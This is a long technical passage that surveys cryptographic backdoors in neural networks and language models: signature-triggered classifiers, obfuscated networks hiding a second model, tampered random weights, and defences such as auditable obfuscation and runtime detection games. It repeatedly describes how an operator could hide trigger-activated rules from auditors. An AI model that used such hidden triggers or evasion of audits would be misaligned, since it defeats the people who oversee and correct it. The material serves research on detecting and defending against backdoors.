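Digital signatures avoid this weakness. A signer has two keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for verifying. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature on a message, but producing a valid signature without the secret key is infeasible. Software companies sign their updates so that computers can reject forged ones.

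Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a backdoor that works on any classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into categories. They begin with a simpler version, in which the trainer divides the input's numbers into n groups and secretly assigns "odd" or "even" to each group. The backdoor activates when the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as assigned. A given input matches a randomly chosen pattern of assignments with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but anyone who knows the pattern can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. Tests can therefore be very unlikely to trigger the backdoor, even though it is available on every input. However, someone who reads the network or collects enough triggered inputs can learn the pattern.

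In the full version, a signature replaces the pattern. The input has three parts: the content w, one bit y that states the desired answer, and n further bits σ. If h is the original model, whose answers run from −1 to 1, the altered model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y)
h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

In a loan application, w would be most of the applicant's details, and the signature would go into digits that nobody looks at closely. The holder of the signing key can get either answer on any application by changing at most n + 1 bits.

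According to the theorem, if unforgeable signatures exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that is black-box undetectable. Any polynomial-time test is almost equally likely to flag the honest model and the altered one, and the difference between the two probabilities shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

The proof shows that any feasible way to detect the backdoor by asking questions would also be a feasible way to forge signatures. The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so an auditor who tells them apart must have submitted one. Suppose a forger has only the verification key. That key is enough to run the altered model, so the forger can answer all the auditor's questions and check each one for a valid signature. When the auditor finds a difference, the forger has a signature that nobody with the signing key produced.

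Even someone with the code could not find an input that sets off the signature check, though they would probably notice the check itself, as Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge. For certain kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that inspection does not expose, as do *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

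### Why one-way functions are enough

The simplest signature scheme signs a single yes or no. The signer picks two long random strings, a and b, and publishes f(a) and f(b), where f is a one-way function. The signer then reveals a to sign "yes" or b to sign "no". Anyone can check the signature by applying f to the revealed string and comparing the result with the published value, but a forger would have to reverse f. This scheme works only once. By 1990, researchers had shown how to use any one-way function to build schemes that sign any number of long messages, and Goldwasser and colleagues rely on that result.

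The backdoor therefore requires only that some kind of cryptography is possible, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains. A breakthrough that exposed all such backdoors would also break the cryptography that protects online banking. Breaking one signature scheme would not be enough, since an operator could switch to another.

One-way functions would not exist if P equalled NP, which roughly means that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026) reported speculation about unpublished AI discoveries in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

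### What a leaked example gives away

Suppose a visitor from the partner website saves a conversation that contains a valid signature and sends it to an auditor. If the backdoor used a fixed passphrase instead, the auditor could copy it and trigger the rule at will. But the signature-based backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one, even if the auditor can choose many inputs and have the key holder sign them all.

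The formal definition compares someone who can request triggered versions of any inputs with someone who has only the model. It requires that the first person be at most negligibly better than the second at producing a new input that flips the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues use a comparison because many ordinary classifiers already have inputs on which a tiny change flips the answer, and someone might find those without a key.

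The definition still lets the auditor resend the saved conversation. If the assistant pushes the brand every time, and stops when the auditor changes one character of the signature, that is good evidence of a hidden rule. But the auditor cannot change the question from kettles to toasters and keep the rule active, because the old signature does not fit the new message. One leaked conversation can therefore show that a rule exists without letting the auditor find out what else it does.

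The shop could limit even this by requiring the signed message to include the current date and having the system check it. A saved conversation would then stop working the next day.

### The price of staying hidden

If a secret rule is undetectable, the inputs that trigger it must be extremely rare among ordinary ones. Suppose the shop's rule has no key, and the shop has a million ordinary conversations and expects an auditor to send 10,000 similar ones. To keep the auditor's chance of triggering the rule below 5%, the shop can let it act in only about five of the million. If the auditor sends ten times as many, the rule can act only a tenth as often.

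A key removes this limit only for messages that a key holder has prepared. The shop also has to trust the partner website, which must either hold the signing key or ask the shop for a signature each time. In the loan example, every applicant who buys the service could report it.

Each use also leaves a record, because the signature is part of the input. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, hid signatures in the least significant bits of images. One of their schemes uses signatures of 64 bytes, or 512 bits. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so it can easily hold a signature of that size without visible change. Written as letters, digits and symbols, the same signature takes about 86 characters and would stand out at the end of an ordinary question. A second scheme, designed to resist quantum computers, uses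 signatures of 2,420 bytes, which did not fit into the smaller images they used.

Anyone who later obtains the verification key can find every triggered conversation among those saved. Since nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the signing key, the shop could hardly explain the matches as coincidence. The shop might delete its own logs, but the partner and the customers may have copies.

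Finally, the trigger is fragile. In experiments by Ngo and colleagues, moving the signature by even one pixel stopped it from changing the classifier's behaviour. A system that resizes images or rephrases messages before they reach the model could disable the backdoor without anyone knowing it was there. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a damaged message remains readable, can make the trigger sturdier.

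### Which instructions can hide this way

A passphrase fits these conditions, and so does a command meant only for the operator's engineers. Some legitimate secrets also fit. Ngo and colleagues used signatures to watermark a model, so that its owner can prove that a stolen copy is theirs. The owner keeps 100 images with deliberately wrong labels. With valid signatures, the model returned the owner's labels for all 100 images. Without valid signatures, one classifier returned those labels for 14% of the images and another for none.

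The theorem does not cover most of what operators put in a system prompt. A general bias towards one brand, an instruction about tone and a ban on discussing a rival's products all affect ordinary conversations. These rules are useful because they act often, so an operator cannot rely on the theorem to keep such a prompt confidential.

The politically loyal models that Lamerton and Roger trained fall somewhere in between. Their rule needs no key, so an auditor who thinks of imitating a user with the right extreme views can trigger it. The rule stays hidden only as long as the auditor doesn't think of this, and a tip-off or a lucky guess can give them the idea. The shop's rule about gift-buyers with no price limit has the same weakness.

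### Do trained models contain signature checks?

Language models learn from examples, and nobody expects training to produce a signature check by chance. Srivastava says that the limits concern worst-case systems and do not imply that typical trained models contain such hidden rules. Attackers usually plant backdoors by adding poisoned examples to the training data, and Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe methods for detecting these backdoors and finding their triggers in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*. The theorem gives no reason to think that a trigger learned from examples is as well hidden as a signature.

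But an operator could attach the check to the model as separate code instead of training it in. Michael Kim, one of the researchers behind the theorem, told Quanta Magazine that a short piece of Python could do this. Commercial AI products already surround their models with other software. Barrett and colleagues list prompt assembly, memory, access rules, tools and monitors among the parts of a realistic deployment, and a signature check would not look unusual among them.

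The check can also be built into the network. Any logic circuit can be rewritten as a neural network, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that four layers are enough for some signature schemes. These layers run alongside the original ones, so a network that already has at least four gets no deeper. Further training need not remove the check, because they also show how to build networks whose weights do not change under the standard training method. They could not prove that the resulting weights would look natural to someone inspecting them.

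Ngo and colleagues built the version with separate code and ran it on real image classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the clean model was 80.11% accurate, and so was the backdoored model when the input had no valid signature. With a valid signature, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 1.03%.

The theorem's definition of undetectability considers only the answers, but the experiment showed that response time can also be a clue. Extracting the longer signatures from images took up to 25.8 times as long as running the smallest classifier, and the program attempts the extraction on every image, so an auditor who timed the responses might well have noticed. A chatbot would be harder to catch this way, because checking a short signature in plain text takes well under a millisecond and writing an answer usually takes seconds.

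## Whether code or weights can be shown without revealing the secret

An auditor who could read the shop's code would probably notice a signature check, even if they couldn't trigger it. The shop may have to show the code because a regulator demands a copy or customers want to run the assistant on their own computers, but it could obfuscate the code first. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated code would learn nothing they couldn't learn by asking the assistant questions.

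### The virtual black box

Barak and colleagues turned this ideal, the virtual black box, into a definition. They treat a program P as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates. An obfuscator O turns P into a new circuit O(P) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. It must also keep P's workings secret in the following sense. For every feasible method A that reads O(P) and answers yes or no, there must be a feasible method S that can only query P and answers yes almost equally often:

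|Pr[A(O(P)) = yes] − Pr[S^P = yes]| ≤ μ

Here S^P means that S can query P but not read it. The gap μ must shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size n of P grows.

Limiting A to yes/no answers makes the condition much easier to meet. If A could give any kind of output, it could simply output O(P), a complete working program that nobody could produce from queries alone if the rule is unlearnable. No obfuscator could meet the condition for such a rule. With yes/no answers, the obfuscator only has to protect single facts, such as whether the assistant ever favours a brand. Barak and colleagues proved that even this is impossible in general.

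### A program that exposes itself

Suppose the shop's assistant replies with the code word β when a customer types the passphrase α. It also lets customers submit a chatbot of their own, runs that chatbot on α, and reports whether the reply was β. A customer who can only chat with the assistant has no realistic way to build a chatbot that passes this test, but a customer with a copy of the assistant can submit the copy. The copy will pass however thoroughly the shop has scrambled its code, because it still gives the right reply.

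The proof has the same structure. Let α and β be random strings of k binary digits, and define two programs:

C(x) = β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise

D(P) = 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise

Let Z be a program that outputs k zeros on every input. The yes/no fact to protect is whether the first program is C or Z.

Someone who holds obfuscated copies C′ and D′ can tell that C′ is a copy of C rather than Z by running D′ on it once. The result is always 1, because C′ computes the same function as C. If the first program had been a copy of Z, the result would have been 0 unless β happened to be all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ.

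Someone who can only send queries has to guess. Each input to C has about a 2⁻ᵏ chance of being α, and each program submitted to D has about the same chance of passing, because its author doesn't know β. If k is 128, a trillion queries have less than a 10⁻²⁶ chance of revealing anything. So no obfuscator can turn both programs into virtual black boxes.

### From two programs to one

The argument so far needs two programs, C and D, but the shop could merge them into a single program F with an extra input bit that selects which one runs. Someone with a copy of F can recover both programs by fixing that bit to 0 or to 1, then give one to the other as input. This works for programs that accept inputs of any length.

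Circuits are harder, since a circuit has a fixed number of inputs. The obfuscated copy may be too large to fit into D, and enlarging D also enlarges the copy. Barak and colleagues solved this by letting D process the copy one gate at a time. Their new D does three things:

- It gives out the digits of α in encrypted form.
- It takes two encrypted digits, performs one logic operation on them and returns the encrypted result.
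- It checks whether a string of encrypted digits decrypts to β, and if so reveals α.

Someone with a copy of C can follow its wiring and ask D to perform each gate's operation. They end up with an encrypted version of C(α), which is β, and D reveals α in return. Someone without a copy has no wiring to follow and sees only encrypted digits.

This construction assumes that one-way functions exist. An efficient obfuscator would provide a one-way function, so the conclusion that no efficient obfuscator works for every circuit holds without any assumptions.

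Barak and colleagues also built programs that expose far more than one fact. From any working copy, a reader can reconstruct the entire original source code, in time roughly proportional to the square of the copy's running time. Giving the obfuscator unlimited computing time does not help. Nor does restricting it to shallow circuits made of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on and are a simple model of an artificial neuron. (This last extension assumes that a problem such as factoring large numbers is hard.)

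An operator might try to protect the secret by publishing a slightly faulty copy of the program. Suppose the copy is wrong on any given input with probability ε, over the obfuscator's random choices. The obfuscator could use the wiring of one half of the program to predict which inputs the reader will give the other half, and place the errors on those inputs. Barak and colleagues prevent this by having the reader re-encrypt the digits at random before each input. The chance of a wrong answer is then at most 64ε per input, so the reader still recovers the source if ε is small enough. In 2010 they left open what happens if the copy only has to be right on most inputs of some typical kind.

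These programs are contrived, and nobody has shown that a real chatbot resembles them. But the same technique produces signature schemes that are secure in the usual sense, even though anyone who has a program that can sign messages can extract the signing key from it. If the kettle shop wanted its partner website to sign messages without learning the key, it could not rely on a general-purpose obfuscator to hide the key in the signing program.

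### Three kinds of rule

Whether code can keep a secret therefore depends on the rule.

Barak and colleagues point out that a rule is trivial to obfuscate if it can be learned from queries. The obfuscator learns the rule by querying the program, without using the source code, and publishes the learned copy. Anyone else with query access could have produced that copy, so it reveals nothing that queries would not.

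An auditor needs about 50 queries to learn the shop's rule, which has three conditions among 40 known features, so there was little to protect. The published copy still hides the wording of the original instruction, because the learner never saw it. The proof requires a method that learns the rule exactly, because a copy that is only accurate on average could miss a rare trigger.

Some unlearnable rules are also safe to publish. A password check is the standard example. Instead of the password p, the program stores f(p), where f is a suitable one-way function. It then applies f to each attempt and compares the result with the stored value. A reader sees f(p) but can't feasibly recover p. f must satisfy a stronger condition than being one-way, because a one-way function can still reveal half its input.

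*Auditable Obfuscation*, by Banerjee and Galbraith, discusses obfuscators for richer rules of this kind. One type handles conjunctions, which require certain features to have certain values and ignore the rest. The shop's conditional rule is a conjunction. With three conditions it is learnable, but with 40 randomly chosen ones it is infeasible to find by asking or, under cryptographic assumptions, to read from the code. Another type handles compute-and-compare programs, which calculate something from the input and check whether the result equals a secret value.

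These guarantees apply to secrets drawn at random from a large set. The rule about gift-buyers with no price limit is not random, and having the code makes it easier to guess, because the auditor can try millions of conversations on a private copy with no query limit and no operator watching.

Finally, some rules, such as the merged program F, can't be hidden from anyone who has a working copy. Under suitable assumptions, each half of the two-program example is safe on its own. C is a password check that returns a message, and D is a compute-and-compare program, since it runs P on α and compares the result with β. A person can learn the secret only if they have both programs. An operator who publishes two separately obfuscated programs that share a secret therefore can't assume that the pair is safe.

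| Rule | Example | What obfuscated code adds to queries |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable from queries | Three conditions among 40 known features | Nothing |
| Unlearnable, but possible to obfuscate | A random passphrase | Nothing feasible to extract, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Revealed by any working copy | C and D merged into one program | Up to the whole source code |

It is not known where many rules belong in this table. For example, nobody has proved that the behaviour of any large language model is learnable, safely obfuscatable or self-revealing.

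### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Since the virtual black box is impossible in general, cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO obfuscator must preserve what a program does. It must also ensure that if two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no feasible test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

Suppose the shop has two versions of its assistant that are the same length and behave identically. One contains the note "this brand pays us commission" and the other "clear the old stock". After obfuscation, no feasible test can show which note the original contained. iO therefore hides an instruction's wording and any stated motive that doesn't affect the answers.

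Indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't necessarily hide the rule. An obfuscator with unlimited time could list all the programs of a given size that compute the same function and publish the first in alphabetical order. This satisfies the definition perfectly, because the obfuscator would publish the same program for any two equivalent programs of that size. But the published program might be easy to read.

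There is still a good argument for using iO. Some other method, perhaps undiscovered, might turn the shop's program P into an equivalent program P′ that hides the secret. If P is padded with useless instructions until it is as long as P′, no feasible test can distinguish iO(P) from iO(P′). Anyone who had P′ could compute iO(P′) themselves, so iO(P) reveals no more than P′ would. iO therefore hides whatever any equivalent program of comparable size can hide, but the operator can't tell from this whether that includes the secret.

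Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use obfuscation to publish their models' weights while revealing no more than queries do. This would save the companies the cost of running the models for users. But revealing no more than queries do is the virtual black box property, which iO does not guarantee. The researchers also acknowledge that obfuscation does not protect against attacks that infer a model's training data from its answers.

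For two decades nobody knew whether iO was possible under assumptions that cryptographers trust. Kalavasis and colleagues credit Jain, Lin and Sahai with the breakthrough, a construction published in 2021. One of its assumptions is that a relative of the noisy parity problem is hard. iO still takes too much computation for any operator to protect a large language model with it. In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa wrote in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that backdoors built with iO are still far from practical.

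### Hiding a backdoor in an obfuscated network

A model with a backdoor and one without give different answers on triggered inputs, so the definition of iO does not directly cover them. Goldwasser and colleagues noted in 2022 that iO's guarantee alone was too weak to make a backdoor white-box undetectable, meaning that no feasible test can find it even with the full weights. Kalavasis and colleagues overcame this limitation with a pseudorandom generator, a function G that stretches a random seed of λ bits into 2λ bits that look random.

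They first convert the trained network into a circuit. Then they choose a secret seed s, store the value v = G(s) in the circuit, and add a check. The backdoor acts only if part of the input is a seed that G turns into v. The proof that nobody can detect this after obfuscation has three steps:

1. Replace v with a truly random string of 2λ digits. No feasible test can notice the change, because G's outputs look random.
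2. G has at most 2^λ possible outputs, while there are 2^(2λ) strings of that length. A random string is therefore an output of G with probability at most 2^(−λ). Otherwise no seed can pass the check, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one.
3. iO makes two equivalent circuits of the same size indistinguishable, so the obfuscated circuit with the dead check looks like the obfuscated honest circuit.

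The backdoored circuit is therefore indistinguishable from the honest one after obfuscation, and the two remain indistinguishable when converted back into networks. For classifiers, Kalavasis and colleagues also require a valid signature on each triggered input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable.

The comparison is between two obfuscated networks, which is a major limitation. If most developers released ordinary weights, an obfuscated network would stand out, and an auditor could refuse to approve it. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that honest companies also have reasons to obfuscate, and compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. The Office example shows that buyers tolerate unreadable software, but an auditor with legal powers may not.

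In the version for language models, the trigger switches on a complete second model inside the first. The user hides the seed in the wording of a prompt that otherwise looks normal. The construction assumes that the seed can be hidden reliably this way. It also omits the signature, so anyone who learns the seed from one leaked prompt can use it in others.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

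An operator may not need obfuscation if the honest model already contains numbers that look random. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this for random Fourier features, a way of training a network with one hidden layer. The network sorts an input x into one of two classes according to the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random, leaves them alone, and learns only the weights wᵢ from data.

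A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s, then draws vectors gᵢ that look random but make gᵢ · s very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input shifts every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign, and so does the classification.

The trainer can otherwise use exactly the algorithm and data that the client specified, then hand over the finished network and all the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that detecting the tampering is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems involve finding a grid point unusually close to the origin.

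This backdoor is easy to copy, unlike one that checks for a signature. An auditor who has the same input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get s, then use s on any other input.

Bogdanov and colleagues make a more serious criticism, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. A backdoor is valuable only if its owner can do something that others can't. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor can flip a classifier's answer with much smaller changes to the input than ordinary classifiers require. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The proof that nobody can detect the backdoor still stands, but the backdoor gives its owner no real advantage.

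### Networks that are statistically close to honest ones

Bogdanov and colleagues set out to build a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix A with m rows and n columns, where m is much smaller than n. Its entries come from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
- The later layers can stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors, so different inputs to these layers can't produce almost the same output.
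- The network's inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

The trainer picks a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, then draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. For any input x, A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost Ax. The later layers preserve this closeness, so the network gives x and x + z nearly identical outputs. This backdoor makes different inputs look alike to the network, which is the opposite of what the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues does. Someone could use it to get an altered image past a system that compares pictures.

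The total variation distance between the honest and altered networks, counting every weight, is at most about √(m/n), where m is the number of rows and n is the number of inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. This limits how well any test can tell the networks apart, even with unlimited computing power. With a million inputs and 100 rows, the bound would be around 1%.

The bound is almost tight, because a simple test comes close to it. The test adds up the squares of A's entries. The total is slightly lower than it should be because the trainer has removed nearly all of each row's component in the direction of z. In a demonstration on small pictures of clothing, A had 256 rows and 784 columns, so the expected sum is about 200,700. The tampering lowers it by about 256, while chance typically moves it by about 630. An auditor would therefore get only weak evidence from one such network,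 but could detect the pattern in a collection of networks from the same trainer.

Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength as a ratio. They take the smallest gap between two outputs that a feasible method can achieve without the key and divide it by the largest gap that the owner's pairs produce. A ratio above 1 means the owner has an advantage. The strength grows roughly as 2^(n/m), reduced by factors that depend on the network's size and on how much the later layers distort distances. In experiments on a single layer with 100 inputs, the planted vector brought the output hundreds of millions of times closer to zero than the best result from three standard methods.

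That advantage is much larger than the theorem guarantees, but to get it the researchers made the planted products so small that the proof of statistical closeness no longer applies. They think the tampering may still be infeasible to detect, but they have not proved it.

The proof that outsiders can't match the owner assumes that problems about lattices without special structure are hard. The quantum attack Anthropic reported in November 2026 does not affect this assumption, since CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes it as an attack on structured lattices and reports no improvement against unstructured ones.

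The conditions on the network exclude most commercial systems. Developers normally train a chatbot's first layer, which breaks the first condition. Even an ordinary classifier with ten categories tends to break the second, because it reduces many numbers to ten. The demonstration therefore used a network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers for comparison.

The same planted vector can prove ownership. If the trainer reveals z, anyone can check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros, and nobody else could feasibly have found a vector with this property.

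### Why these methods do not hide a general goal

All of these backdoors let someone steer the model's answers to particular inputs. Neither they nor the signature check could hide a general preference for one kettle brand, because ordinary questions would reveal it. An auditor who has the weights can also run the model, so a change that escapes every feasible test of the weights must also escape every feasible test of the answers. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues describe, a model that was 99% accurate before the tampering must stay almost as accurate, losing no more than the total variation distance.

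The second model in the construction by Kalavasis and colleagues comes closest to having a hidden goal. It could pursue any objective throughout a conversation, but only after someone supplies the trigger.

As with the signature check, a defender may be able to disable these backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to an input several times and averaging the model's answers. This removes any effect that depends on a change much smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes. Too much noise also makes the model less accurate.

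### Letting an auditor check the obfuscation

Banerjee and Galbraith consider a software developer who sends a program to an outside company for obfuscation. The company could add a master password that unlocks every program it processes. They show that for several published obfuscators, including some for conjunctions and for compute-and-compare programs, even the developer, who has the original source, could not feasibly tell the result from an honest one. With other obfuscators, including one for password checks, the company could not add a master password undetected.

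The trick works because obfuscators make many random choices, and a dishonest one can replace some of them with values it has chosen. Banerjee and Galbraith's remedy, auditable obfuscation, requires the obfuscator to generate all its random choices from one short seed, using a pseudorandom generator, and to give the seed to the auditor. The auditor runs the same procedure on the original source with the same seed and checks that the result matches the obfuscated program exactly.

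A dishonest company can still try many seeds and keep the one it likes best, but it can try only a limited number. If one of a thousand seeds gave it a faulty program, an honest run would also have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing that fault. A well-designed obfuscator makes such faults far rarer than that.

This arrangement would let an operator keep a secret from the public while showing it to the auditor. Banerjee and Galbraith give the example of an app store that sees the source code and checks each program, but sells customers only an obfuscated version. The kettle shop could do the same with a small piece of code that decides which brand to show first. The auditor would read the rule and confirm that customers receive only that rule.

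The check takes a lot of computation, because the auditor has to repeat the whole obfuscation. Checking a random sample of the steps would take less but could miss a single altered value. The auditor also needs to know how the obfuscator works, which its maker may regard as a trade secret.

A similar check works against backdoors hidden in a model's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that one honest server is enough. The trainer would then have to prove that it used them and followed the agreed procedure, and the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This is practical only if the client can specify the whole training procedure in advance. A client who hires an AI company for its expertise usually can't, because the company decides how to train the model.

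## Recognising a hidden rule at the moment it acts

Even if nobody can find the shop's passphrase in advance, it has no effect until it appears in a message. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers could check each message as it arrives and withhold the answer if the message looks like a trigger. This avoids the search at which the auditor failed, because the company only has to check messages that people actually send.

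Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, modelled this task as a game between an attacker, who plants a backdoor, and a defender, who has to notice when it activates.

### The rules of the game

The game involves functions that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to recommend the brand. They all belong to a class F, which could be every model of a certain design.

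1. The attacker chooses an original function f from F and a distribution D of ordinary inputs. The attacker already knows what method the defender will use.
2. A referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must answer differently from f on x*, but on a random input from D it may differ from f with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

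The defender can read the function and run it on random inputs from D, but never sees f and f* side by side. Random guessing wins half the time. F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

### Why the trigger is random

If the attacker could pick the trigger, the defender's task would be hopeless, because the attacker could take two functions that differ on a few inputs and call either one the original. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this, but only if the attacker has already committed to f.

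Christiano and colleagues use password checks to show why it matters whether the attacker sees x* before choosing f. Let 1_a be the function that answers 1 on the input a and 0 on everything else, and let the inputs be random strings of n binary digits. If the attacker sees x* first, they can choose f = 1_{x*} and f* = 1_b, where b is another random string. These functions differ on only two of the 2ⁿ inputs. The attacker has removed a special case at x* instead of adding one, and the defender can't tell which function they have been given, because either way they receive a check for a random password and an unrelated random input.

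Under the real rules, the attacker has to choose a function f = 1_a before the trigger x* is drawn at random. The trigger is almost certainly not a, so f returns 0 on it, and the only function in the class that returns 1 on it is 1_{x*}. The defender can therefore check whether the input is the password, and is wrong with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

### VC dimension and the main theorem

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the functions in F can produce every possible combination of answers.

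Rules of the form "recommend the brand if the customer's budget is at least t" have VC dimension 1. A single budget can get either answer, depending on t, but no value of t gives "yes" at £30 and "no" at £60. Rules that also have an upper limit have VC dimension 2. They can produce any combination of answers on two budgets, but with three, they can't give "yes" for the lowest and highest and "no" for the one in between. Password checks have VC dimension 1, since none of them accepts more than one input.

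If the defender has unlimited computing time, the theorem puts the best achievable confidence at

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The full proof supplies constants. If d is the VC dimension, the defender can keep the probability of losing below 15dε, while some attacker can push it up to at least (d − 1)ε/2, or to one half if that is smaller. For d = 100 this gives:

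| How often f and f* may differ (ε) | Confidence the defender can guarantee | Confidence no defender can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | about 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.985% | 99.9995% |

A rare exception is harder for an auditor to find by testing in advance, but easier for a defender to recognise when it acts, because it fits badly with everything else the function does.

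### Predicting the answer and taking a vote

The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and uses the results to predict what the original function would have returned for the current input. The defender then compares this prediction with the suspect function's actual output. A mismatch suggests a backdoor.

Too few samples give a poor prediction, but too many may include some of the inputs that the attacker changed, and the prediction then reproduces the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) samples, so the chance of including a changed input is at most one in five. They then repeat the procedure with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

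With d = 100 and ε = 1 in 100,000, each prediction uses 20,000 samples. If none of the samples has been changed, a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth gets such predictions wrong at most 0.5% of the time. After 2,000 repetitions, the chance that changed inputs have spoiled a quarter of the votes is below 0.005%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from inputs that are hard to predict even from clean samples, and it adds up to the 1.5% in the table.

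No defender can do much better, because an attacker can use inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers. The attacker sets the original answers at random and then flips the answer for the trigger input. The answers are still random after the flip, so the defender cannot detect it.

The voting defence doesn't require reading the code, so someone with only black-box access could run it if they had enough ordinary answers and the suspicious message. Hiding the weights therefore doesn't protect an operator from a customer who saves a strange conversation and passes it to an auditor.

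For large models the guarantee is very weak. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. With a billion parameters, a 99% guarantee would require ε to be below about one in 1.5 trillion. The center acknowledges that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, but points out that the defence uses learning, so it benefits whenever learning works better in practice than the theory guarantees.

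### When the defender has limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. A practical defender needs a faster method, which exists for some classes of functions. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time method can, with high probability, use random examples to find a close approximation to any function in the class. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) surveys research on such classes and finds that simpler functions tend to be easy to learn and more complex ones hard.

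Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if ε is small enough. The defender replaces the slow prediction method with the fast learner and takes the vote as before.

A class of functions can also be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ completely random functions, which every player can evaluate by consulting a shared random table. Nobody can learn one efficiently from examples, because knowing its answers on some inputs doesn't help predict the rest. But any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* close enough to f, and the defender can accept everything.

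The defender wins trivially here because the attacker can't plant a backdoor, so Christiano and colleagues also give each function one exceptional input with its own answer. The attacker can then plant a backdoor, but the defender can read the code and check whether the input it was given is the exception. These functions need the random table, which real programs don't have, but the researchers conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace it.

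Decision trees are a more natural case. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random and each tree has at most s leaves, the end points where it gives an answer. The defender follows the input's path through the tree and rejects the input if the tree checks too many different features along the way.

This works because the two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same leaf as x* in both f and f*. These inputs therefore have total probability at most ε. A path that checks k features has probability 2⁻ᵏ, so at least one of x*'s two paths must be long. A random input rarely takes a long path in the original tree, f, which has only s leaves, so the long path is almost certainly in f*.

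For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender rejects any input whose path checks 17 or more features. This works if ε is below one in 10 billion. The method needs no samples and takes no more time than running the tree once, whereas any learning method needs many examples.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it uses the way a function computes its answer, and they want to find more such defences. A simple version, which looks for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs when the trigger arrives, fails for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight when the formula is run on random inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler form would expose the backdoor.

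### Circuits that no fast defender can check

The attacker wins for general polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The construction uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be "punctured" at one input. The punctured key still gives the correct output for every other input, but the output at the punctured input looks random to anyone who has only that key.

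The original function f is an obfuscated program containing the full key. For f*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, writes in the opposite answer for x*, and obfuscates the result. The proof compares both with a third program, which has the punctured key and the correct answer written in:

- The third program computes exactly the same function as f, so after obfuscation no feasible test can distinguish them.
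- It differs from f* only in the answer written in for x*, and the punctured key gives no feasible way to tell which answer is correct.

Even with the complete code and the trigger, a fast defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because f and f* differ on just one input in 2ⁿ.

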